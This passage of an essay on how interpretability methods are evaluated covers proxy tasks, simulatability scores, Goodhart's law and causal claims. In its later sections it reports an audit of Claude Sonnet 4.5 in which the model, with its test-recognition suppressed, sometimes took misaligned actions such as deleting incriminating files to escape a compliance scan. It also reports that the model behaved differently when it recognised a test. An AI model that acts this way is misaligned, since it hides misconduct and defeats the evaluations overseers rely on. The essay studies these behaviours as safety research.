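Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks differ in how much attention they demand. Predicting the AI's answer requires studying the explanation, but someone deciding about a meal can skip it and accept the recommendation. In a small follow-up, 11 people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the explanations that showed similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Having to talk may have made them read the explanations more carefully, so the think-aloud method itself may have changed the result.

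People's opinions of explanations were no better a guide in experiments by Hase and Bansal, who asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 whether an explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Explanations that combined four methods received some of the highest ratings but didn't clearly help participants predict the model's output. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in participants' accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so the study can't rule out a modest link between ratings and accuracy.

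Even two tests of simulatability can give different results. The method that showed people a similar known case raised accuracy by almost 10 points in counterfactual simulation but lowered it by 2.6 points in forward simulation. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on the income data but by only 1 point on film reviews. The margins of error are around 9 or 10 points, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

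### Language models that explain themselves

In more recent studies, the explanations often come from the model itself, and other language models often replace the human participants. When a language model makes the predictions, a good score is evidence about how people use explanations only if the result carries over to people.

In January 2026, Hong and Roth tested both kinds of predictor in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. They asked a model a yes-or-no question, such as "Do all birds fly?", and then a changed version, such as "Do some birds fly?". The predictor saw the first question and answer, with or without the model's explanation, and guessed the model's answer to the second.

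When 28 people read GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy in predicting the model's answers rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct answers in 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model, but such a small gain could be chance. Raising confidence without a matching rise in accuracy could also do harm. The researchers use one participant's case to show how a persuasive detail can lead someone away from a correct guess. The participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would label police work dangerous.

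The language models appeared to benefit far more. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger model's by about 15. These averages cover explanations from three models, while the people read only GPT-4's. The language models could also decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. A researcher who had used only language models would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped people.

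In August, *Would this change your answer?* tested explanations of odd behaviour that arose naturally. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts when the code's two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". An AI agent found thousands of cases like this and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. The researchers then trained two Qwen models on the resulting explanations of their own behaviour. They scored the explanations the trained models wrote by asking other language models to predict which edits would change the behaviour.

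These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which already predicted well from the conversation alone and were capable enough to act on the explanations' false claims. Someone who tested only with a weak predictor would have concluded that the training worked.

The larger Qwen model also improved on a more common test, in which researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether the model's explanation mentions that it used the hint. Its accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68, slightly above the 0.64 of Claude Opus 4.8, which explained the same answers as an outside observer. The training therefore looked successful on one proxy task and harmful on another. In earlier work that the paper cites, a training method raised scores by 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but by only 2 on a more general set of questions.

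The same study tried three tools that read a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. Such tools had helped investigators find goals that researchers had planted in models, but none of the three improved Claude Opus 4.8's predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, its probability of ranking a true claim above a false one changed by −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero.

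Success at finding planted goals may not carry over to explaining ordinary behaviour. The paper suggests that a planted goal shows up in the activations as something out of place, whereas the cause of a natural mistake is usually an ordinary part of the prompt. The tools' outputs mostly mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but rarely connected them. One tool, which describes activations in sentences, stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

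The August test is itself a proxy, as the paper acknowledges, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. The test also barred the predictor from altering activations, since that would come close to running the experiment, though researchers often use interpretability tools this way. The paper argues that a proxy is unavoidable because people most need these tools when they can't check the answer any other way. It also argues that a tool that fails where the answer is known deserves less trust where the answer is unknown. That seems right when the questions are similar, but it is hard to say how similar a mistake about parameter names is to a concealed motive.

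### Good scores without the explanation

A test can also fail because the predictor doesn't need the explanation. In September, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* examined a test in which a language model reads explanations of a classifier and predicts its decisions, such as which profession it assigns to a short biography. The researchers chose the test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which means a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5.

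On several datasets, predictors scored above 0.7 when they knew only the task and the names of the classes. To reach 0.7, a predictor that is right about every case the classifier got right must also match a share *x* of its mistakes:

½ × 1 + ½ × *x* = 0.7, so *x* = 0.4

The predictors therefore reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier, presumably because they found the same texts misleading. Explanations helped a little, most clearly when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. But quite different explanations could get the same score. On the task of telling dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method described the classifier's concept of a dentist with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry", another listed "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against it, and both scored 0.712.

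An earlier framework had tried to prevent this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the predictor would have to learn from the explanations what each label meant. The September study also got around this, using a deliberately useless explanation that gave the name of the predicted class as the reason for the prediction, so that "Class_0" was paired with "surgeon". This revealed what the label meant and nothing about how the classifier worked, yet it beat every real explanation method in the study. The predictors were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters and no chain of thought, and larger ones might make better use of explanations.

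Chen found a similar problem in October with fuzzing, the test that scores feature descriptions using marked tokens. Neuronpedia, a public website, stores the results of many such tests. For 500 features of GPT-2, it had cut each passage to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activation, so the peak was exactly in the middle in 91.3% of the passages that activated the feature. The marks in the false cases hardly ever included the middle token.

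A rule that accepts a passage whenever the middle token is marked, without using the description, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. The website hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. A second rule that only counted the marks depended less on the reconstruction and still scored 0.969.

The language models didn't necessarily use these shortcuts. They were nearly always right in the 16 cases per model where the position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer, but the study couldn't determine whether they used the number of marks. To test whether scorers can use descriptions, Chen cut new passages at random positions and had scorers predict the activation of each token. Predictions from Jev, a commercial model, had a correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations when it was given the right descriptions, and 0.013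 when the descriptions were shuffled between features. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. So at least some scorers use the descriptions.

Jev's scores averaged 0.478 on the website's passages and were lower on the new ones, but the features ranked in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.73). The scores may therefore be more reliable for comparing how well different features are described than for proving that a given description is good. The new passages were also longer, so their position may not be the only reason for the drop.

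### Goodhart's law

In most of these cases the proxy was faulty from the start. Under Goodhart's law, even a good proxy tends to become a bad one once people aim at it, because they find ways to raise it that do nothing for the purpose behind it.

Suppose that useful explanations usually have high simulatability scores, and researchers then choose interpretability methods by their scores or train models to raise them. Some changes will raise the score by making explanations more useful, and others by exploiting the test. If exploiting the test is easier, changes that do so will accumulate. The score rises either way, so researchers who look only at the score won't notice.

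The useless explanation that named the predicted class shows how this could happen. A search for the highest score on that test would have favoured methods that leaked labels, even though nobody had trained a method to do so. Chen has more direct evidence from a small model trained on the website's passages to predict which tokens activate a feature. It achieved a correlation of 0.526 on features it had not seen, compared with 0.438 for an identical model trained without descriptions. On passages cut at random positions, the first model's score fell by 63%, while Jev's fell by 31%. Training on the faulty test seems to have made the model depend more on the test's faults.

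Nanda's team at Google DeepMind raises Goodhart's law as a risk of its own approach. The team recommends that researchers regularly try to break their proxy tasks and change any that stop tracking the goal. It still thinks proxies are necessary because its goal concerns future AI systems that nobody can study yet.

Critics can fairly reply that this advice leaves out the hardest part, which is deciding how often to check a proxy, who should check it, and what result should make a team stop trusting it. A researcher who has spent months improving a score is also badly placed to look for reasons to discard it. Finding out that a proxy has stopped tracking its goal seems to require some other measure of the goal, and a team with that measure might not have needed the proxy.

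This last point is too strong, because people can discover that a measure is wrong without having a better one. Daniell showed that Wedgwood's clay scale was badly off even though he had no thermometer that worked at those temperatures. Likewise, we don't need to know the right descriptions to see that a score can't be measuring their quality if it barely changes when someone shuffles them. Researchers may also suspect a measure because a result is too good, as happened when Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in one of Anthropic's evaluations. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

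But the critics are right that checks like these can only reveal faults that somebody thinks to look for, and that a proxy that passes them may still have drifted from the real purpose. Researchers could partly address this by deciding in advance which result would make them abandon a proxy. Chen comes close to this by fixing a list of rules that ignore the description before the test. A score counts as evidence about a description only if it beats every rule on the list, and if shuffling the descriptions brings it down to the best rule's level or below. This tells researchers when to stop trusting the score, though only for one kind of failure.

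### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to run the test without explanations as well and report the difference, as in Hase and Bansal's work and in Normalized Simulatability Gain. This would have exposed the problem with the scores above 0.7 immediately. But the difference doesn't show why an explanation helps. An explanation that leaks a hidden label would still pass, because it improves on having no explanation.

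A leakage baseline covers that gap. If a deliberately empty explanation that gives away the answer does better than the real methods, the ranking isn't measuring what they reveal about the model. Merely hiding the class names inside the explanations wouldn't be enough, because a synonym can give them away too. For fuzzing, it may be possible to remove the leak altogether. Chen proves that a rule which sees only the marks can't have a balanced accuracy above

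½ × (1 + *D*)

where *D* is the largest difference between how often any pattern of marks occurs in true cases and in false ones. If the middle token were marked in 95% of true cases and 5% of false ones, *D* would be at least 0.9, and the rule could score 0.95. If the false cases had marks drawn in the same way as the true ones, *D* would be 0 and the rule could do no better than guessing. Chen has not yet built such a test.

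*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also recommends including more of the model's mistakes in the test cases. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, a predictor with no information about it can score 0.9 by always giving the correct answer. If the classifier is wrong in half the cases, the same strategy scores only 0.5. But as the scores above 0.7 showed, a predictor prone to the same mistakes can still do well. When there are only two possible answers, the share of mistakes can also be too high. If the classifier were wrong in 80% of the test cases, a predictor that picked up on this pattern could score 0.8 by always giving the wrong answer.

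All three remedies make it more likely that a good score depends on the explanation. But only a test of the real decision could have revealed the problem with the apartments or the meals, where people used the explanations in the prediction task but behaved differently when they had something else to do. Buçinca and colleagues recognise that such tests take time and money and could slow research down. They hope that understanding why the two tasks differ will lead to quicker, cheaper tests that predict the outcome correctly. Until then, it makes sense to use stand-in tasks to discard bad methods and to test the remaining ones on real decisions, with enough cases where the model is wrong. In the meal decisions, the two types of explanation led to similar accuracy when the AI was right, so a trial with few AI mistakes might not have shown the difference between them.

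Real trials are possible for doctors and loan officers because someone can eventually find out whether the diagnosis was right or the borrower repaid. Trials are much harder for questions such as whether a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. *Would this change your answer?* notes that Anthropic has used interpretability tools on such questions in its published reports on new models, mostly with caveats about how far to trust the results.

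## What each definition allows one to claim about a model

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on a language model's activations, and it predicts with 95% accuracy whether the model will refuse a request. Under a task-based definition, she can claim to have a good detector of refusals, at least for requests like the ones she tested. If interpretability means having the correct causal explanation, she can't yet claim anything about why the model refuses, because the probe may have picked up something that accompanies refusal without causing it. If an explanation has to answer somebody's question, her result may satisfy an engineer who wants a warning system, but not a user who wants to know why the model refused one request and accepted a similar one.

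### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, offer a way to check whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. They ask researchers to name their estimand (the quantity they want to know) and then work out what evidence they need to estimate it. They distinguish three levels of causal claim, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and use refusal as their example.

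A claim of association is about what goes with what. The researcher records the activations *h* at some layer while the model answers many prompts, and finds that they help her predict refusal:

P(refusal | *h*) ≠ P(refusal)

This supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from the layer's activations, but not that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both these activations and the refusal.

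A claim of intervention is about what happens when someone changes the activations. The researcher replaces *h* with a value *h*′ of her choice, lets the rest of the calculation run, and compares

P(refusal | do(*h* = *h*′)) with P(refusal)

The "do" means that she imposed the value instead of observing it. If the two differ, she can write that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions she tested. She can't write that her intervention will work against new jailbreaks, or that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, since other parts of the network might have the same effect.

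A counterfactual claim is about a single case. Suppose a jailbreak worked on one prompt, and the researcher wants to know what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. A good answer supports a claim about that run, but not about other prompts. Joshi and colleagues hold that evidence at one level never suffices for a claim at a higher level.

Joshi and colleagues argue that answering a counterfactual question about a network requires a causal model that specifies what stays fixed, so rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed isn't enough by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the network and its inputs as already forming such a model. On that view, rerunning the prompt with the same random choices does answer the question, for the exact change the researcher made. Joshi and colleagues' stricter position is more convincing for claims about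 concepts. The claim "the model would have complied if it hadn't recognised the request as harmful" doesn't specify which numbers to change, and different ways of removing the recognition could lead to different outputs.

Even evidence at the right level may fit several answers. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings that look and weigh the same. Only one is magnetised, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, what a researcher can identify in a network depends on what she can do to it.

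How much a researcher needs to identify depends on her purpose. To sort texts into two classes, she can use directions that blend several concepts, because a linear classifier can still separate the classes. For steering, finding the right group of directions may be enough. To edit a single piece of knowledge, she needs the individual directions. A task can therefore determine how much of an explanation has to be right, which is a more limited role than defining what an explanation is.

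### Claims that go further than the evidence

Joshi and colleagues list three common methods whose usual claims exceed their evidence. They place all three claims at the counterfactual level.

| Method | The usual claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | The features correspond to a unique set of concepts. | Association: a sparse set of directions reconstructs the activations well. Other sets might do so too. |
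| Automatic feature descriptions | The feature corresponds to the concept in its description. | Association: the description predicts where the feature is active in new text. |
| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour. | Intervention: ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts. |

Probes have a similar problem, because they can find information that the model may not use. A linear probe can identify parts of speech from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy, and people often conclude that BERT encodes parts of speech. But when other researchers removed the information that such probes use, BERT became hardly any worse at predicting words.

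To find out how common such overstatement is, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 compare the wording of 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. The wording was stronger than the method supported in 99 claims (53.5%). Overstatement was as common in the body of the papers as in the abstracts, where authors have less room for qualifications.

The figure depends heavily on how one reads a few words. The study counted "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" as counterfactual claims, even when hedged with "may". Excluding cases that rested only on such conventional phrases lowers the share to 47%. Seven language models that classified the same claims agreed only moderately. Joshi and colleagues also warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable. Many researchers probably write "encodes" when they mean "is decodable from", which mainly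 misleads readers who don't know the convention.

Researchers can also overstate what steering shows. If adding a direction to the activations makes a model more polite, the researcher has found a way to control politeness, but she hasn't shown that the model represents politeness along that direction. The direction may blend several concepts or act through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

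### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers at Anthropic relied on steering when they audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The problem, according to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, was that as training went on, the model produced more and more remarks that a situation looked like a test. Models that produce such remarks rarely do anything harmful, so good results on safety tests might reveal little about how the model would behave in ordinary use. The model might also recognise a test without mentioning it.

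The researchers used 100 invented scenarios, which they call honeypots, that give the model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model learns from company emails that a compliance scan is about to expose its misconduct, and that it could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The unmodified model mentioned that the scenario might be a test in over 80% of cases, and it took no misaligned action in any of them.

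The researchers then collected 14 directions in the activations that might have something to do with recognising a test. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content" that had become more active on these scenarios during training. The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, they took the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those at the end of "The following is a real scenario". They tested each direction *v* by subtracting it from the activations *h* at every token:

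*h*′ = *h* − α*v*

They chose the strength α by trial and error, because a small value had no effect and a large one made the model incoherent. They left garbled answers out of the results.

Subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. With most of them, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero or rose to 1–5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. The "roughly 8%" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is therefore near the top of the 14 results, not typical of them. Subtracting ten random autoencoder features of the same size, as a control, reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions.

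The effect varied between tests. Without intervention, the model mentioned testing in all 50 scenarios about sabotaging research and never misbehaved. Suppressing the directions led to misaligned actions in at most a few of the 50. In scenarios about financial crimes, the model mentioned testing only 10% of the time without intervention, and its rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero whichever directions the researchers subtracted.

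### Side effects

The increase might have occurred because subtracting a direction damaged the model, and have nothing to do with recognising tests. Equally large changes to the activations using random features caused no misbehaviour, which is evidence against this explanation. But in the scenario with the incriminating files, the altered model deleted them without discussing the decision, which Anthropic found unusual for misbehaviour in an unaltered model. Anthropic thought the change might have weakened the model's reasoning somewhat.

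A direction could also combine recognition of tests with something else that keeps the model honest. Anthropic thinks this is less likely, because neither its pairs of prompts nor the texts that activate the features seem to concern good or bad behaviour, but it can't rule out the possibility. This seems more of a concern for the feature labelled "fake or suspicious content", which also makes the model more likely to produce the word "fraud". In a scenario about falsified records, suppressing that feature might make the model less alert to the fraud rather than to the test. Random features wouldn't reveal this, because they are unrelated to both fraud and tests.

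Anthropic also looked for evidence that didn't involve altering the model. It ran an earlier version ten times on each of the 100 honeypots. In the runs where the model didn't mention testing, the activity of four of the features predicted whether it would misbehave, but only slightly better than chance. This is only an association, but it suggests that the features play some part in the model's normal behaviour.

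A stronger check would use a model whose behaviour outside tests the researchers already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently during evaluations. If suppressing such a model's awareness of being tested brought back the behaviour it shows outside tests, rather than some new kind of misbehaviour, side effects of the suppression would be a less plausible explanation.

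### Three reports of the same audit

A task-based definition allows one to claim that subtracting these directions makes the model mention testing less often and can uncover misbehaviour that the ordinary test missed. The second part of this claim assumes that the subtraction uncovered the misbehaviour rather than caused it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which presents the audit as a good example of task-based work, therefore names side effects as a core difficulty. Success on this task also doesn't justify claiming that the model misbehaves 8% of the time in ordinary use, where no directions are subtracted.

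Someone who wants the correct causal explanation could write that reducing activity along some of these directions increases misaligned actions in some of these scenarios. To claim that the model behaved well *because* it recognised the test, she would have to show that the directions represent that recognition and not, for instance, an alertness to fraud, and trace how the recognition affects the model's choice. Anthropic says it does not yet understand the mechanism. It suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles, and it found no evidence that the model was trying to fool anyone.

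On the view that an explanation answers a particular audience's question, what one can report depends on who is asking. A manager deciding whether to release the model may ask whether she can rely on its score of 0%. One could tell her not to rely on the score alone, because it seems to depend partly on signs that the scenarios are artificial. If the increase was really a side effect, this answer would give her a bad reason to distrust the test. A researcher might ask why the model scored 0% rather than about 11%, as the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 did. Recognition of tests seems to be only part of the answer, since even the most effective subtraction left Sonnet 4.5 below 11%. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because it sets an altered new model against an unaltered old one, which may also be sensitive to tests. A company that wants to know how often the model will delete its files learns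 very little from these answers.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* goes beyond the evidence when it states that the tests "weren't measuring alignment; they were measuring evaluation awareness" and that the model deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic concluded that awareness accounts for some, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models, and didn't claim to have found a motive.

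The intervention did nevertheless allow Anthropic to say that altering these directions changed the model's behaviour in its scenarios. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, said only that it couldn't rule out that awareness partly explained the low rates of deception, according to Fortune (2025). In its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that tests and real use appeared to be largely distinguishable from the model's activations, but that awareness had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. This sensibly separates what the activations contain from how much it affects behaviour.

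*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concludes that partial understanding was enough. Joshi and colleagues object to this approach more generally, arguing that success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail on the goal. In this case, partial understanding was enough to cast doubt on a score of 0%, but not to replace it with a better estimate, which would require ruling out side effects.

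### Explanations as surrogate models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a way to combine tasks with explanations. It treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model that answers questions about the network. A researcher has to declare which questions she wants it to answer and how much weight each gets (μ), which explanations she is willing to consider (*E*), and how she measures the difference between two answers (*D*). The error of an explanation *e* is then

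*L*(*e*) = average, over the questions *q* in μ, of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

One can calculate this for the earlier network in which neurons A and B each copy the input X and either can make the output 1. Suppose X is 1 half the time, and *D* is the share of cases in which the explanation gets the output wrong. The researcher might ask only what the network outputs without intervention, or she might add four more questions with equal weight, about its output when she sets A to 0, A to 1, B to 0 or B to 1.

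| Circuit | Error on the single question | Average error on all five |
|---|---|---|
| Neither neuron | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A only | 0 | 0.2 |
| B only | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both neurons | 0 | 0 |

The circuit containing only A ignores B. It is therefore wrong half the time when B is set to 1. It is also wrong half the time when A is set to 0, because the network can still use B. These two errors of 0.5 give an average error of 0.2 over the five questions. With the single question, three circuits tie. If one of the explanations under consideration is perfect, adding questions can reduce the number of perfect explanations but never increase it.

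Familiar measures are special cases of the general form. For example, interchange-intervention accuracy is 1 − *L* when every question is about swapping activations between runs and *D* counts wrong answers. The general form is useful because it makes the researcher's choices visible.

The proposal doesn't stop a researcher from choosing questions that favour her preferred explanation. The paper allows this, provided she reports her choices so that readers can treat them as assumptions. In the Sonnet audit, for instance, the candidates were 14 directions that the researchers already suspected, plus random ones, so a reader can see that nobody tested a direction for alertness to fraud as a rival. Once the researcher has made her choices, however, it is a matter of fact which explanation has the lowest error. Beisbart and Räz similarly let people choose their question but not the answer. The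 proposal doesn't cover studies of what people understand, so a bank couldn't use it to find out whether its applicants would follow an explanation.

### Validating an inference instead of a score

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt an approach from educational testing called argument-based validity. On this approach, one validates the inference that someone draws from a score, not the score itself. If *M* is the measurement, *A* the additional assumptions and *I* the inference, the argument has the form

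*M* and *A* → *I*

The researcher defines the inference, states the assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against them, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka contrast this procedure with the view that a test is valid when the quality it measures causes the scores. They consider the two compatible because the causal view is about what validity is, while the procedure is about how to establish it.

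To infer from Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% that it would rarely misbehave in ordinary use, one must assume, among other things, that the researchers tried enough scenarios, that the scenarios were independent of the model's training and resembled real situations, and that the model acts the same whether or not it recognises a test. None of these assumptions is secure. A model that misbehaved in 3% of such scenarios would have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 100 without misbehaving. Anthropic acknowledges that the honeypots closely resembled scenarios it had used in training. The steering experiment is evidence that the model acts differently when it recognises a test. It is more defensible to infer that the model rarely misbehaves in scenarios of this kind when it can tell that they are artificial.

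To treat the 8–9% as an estimate of how the model would act if it believed the scenarios were real, one has to argue separately that the subtraction removed the model's recognition of the test and changed nothing else that matters.

With this approach, an interpretability result can count as evidence about one assumption without a full account of the mechanism. But someone has to think of the assumption first, and a team that had never noticed the model's remarks about testing might have missed it.

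### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

In May 2026, Lee and colleagues set out three requirements for interpretability claims, each for a different use. A developer repairing a fault needs a falsifiable claim about its cause, one that an intervention could disprove. An auditor looking for a faulty process behind a normal-looking output needs findings that other people can reproduce on new inputs, because there is no visible error to check them against. Someone trying to prevent failures needs claims that predict them.

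Lee and colleagues illustrate reproducibility with a translation model that uses the masculine form "el doctor" for an English sentence that doesn't mention the doctor's sex. Suppose a neuron causes the model to choose "el". If all the doctors in the data are men and all the men are doctors, nobody can tell whether the neuron responds to the profession or to the sex. Only a response to the profession would suggest bias. Researchers need inputs that separate the two, such as sentences about men who aren't doctors. They also can't assume that a feature keeps its meaning on new data. In one study Lee and colleagues cite, a refusal feature found using chat data didn't carry over to web text.

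The Sonnet audit meets some of these requirements better than others. Its main claim was falsifiable, since the random features could have caused just as much misbehaviour. The increase recurred, though more weakly, in the sabotage scenarios, but not in the financial crime scenarios. The audit couldn't test whether any of its rates predicts behaviour in ordinary use, and Anthropic calls for more realistic tests.

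### The definitions compared

The table shows what each definition, and each of the two combined proposals, allows one to claim about a model. In every row, the further evidence would support a stronger claim than the original measurement does.

| Approach | What one measures | What one may claim | What one may not claim | Evidence that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-based definition | Success at a stated task | The method helps with this task, on cases like those tested. | The explanation is correct, or the method serves its real purpose. | Interventions on the model, and trials of the real decision that include cases where the model is wrong |
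| Correct causal explanation | Whether the model responds to interventions as the explanation implies | Changing this part has this effect under the tested conditions. | This is the only mechanism, it works the same way elsewhere, or people can use the explanation. | Interventions that separate rival explanations, and repetition on new inputs |
| Explanation relative to a question and an audience | Whether particular people can draw the inferences they need | This answers their question and serves their purpose. | It answers other questions, or it is true because they find it useful. | A check of the answer against the model, and what-if questions for the audience |
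| Surrogate models | Average error on a declared set of questions | Of the explanations considered, this one (or this group) answers these questions best. | It answers other questions, or no better explanation exists outside the declared class. | More varied questions, a wider class of explanations and a comparison with random networks |
| Argument-based validity | A score, together with evidence about the assumptions behind an inference | The inference holds as far as the evidence supports its assumptions. | The test is valid for every use. | Evidence about the weakest assumption, and a search for assumptions nobody has listed |
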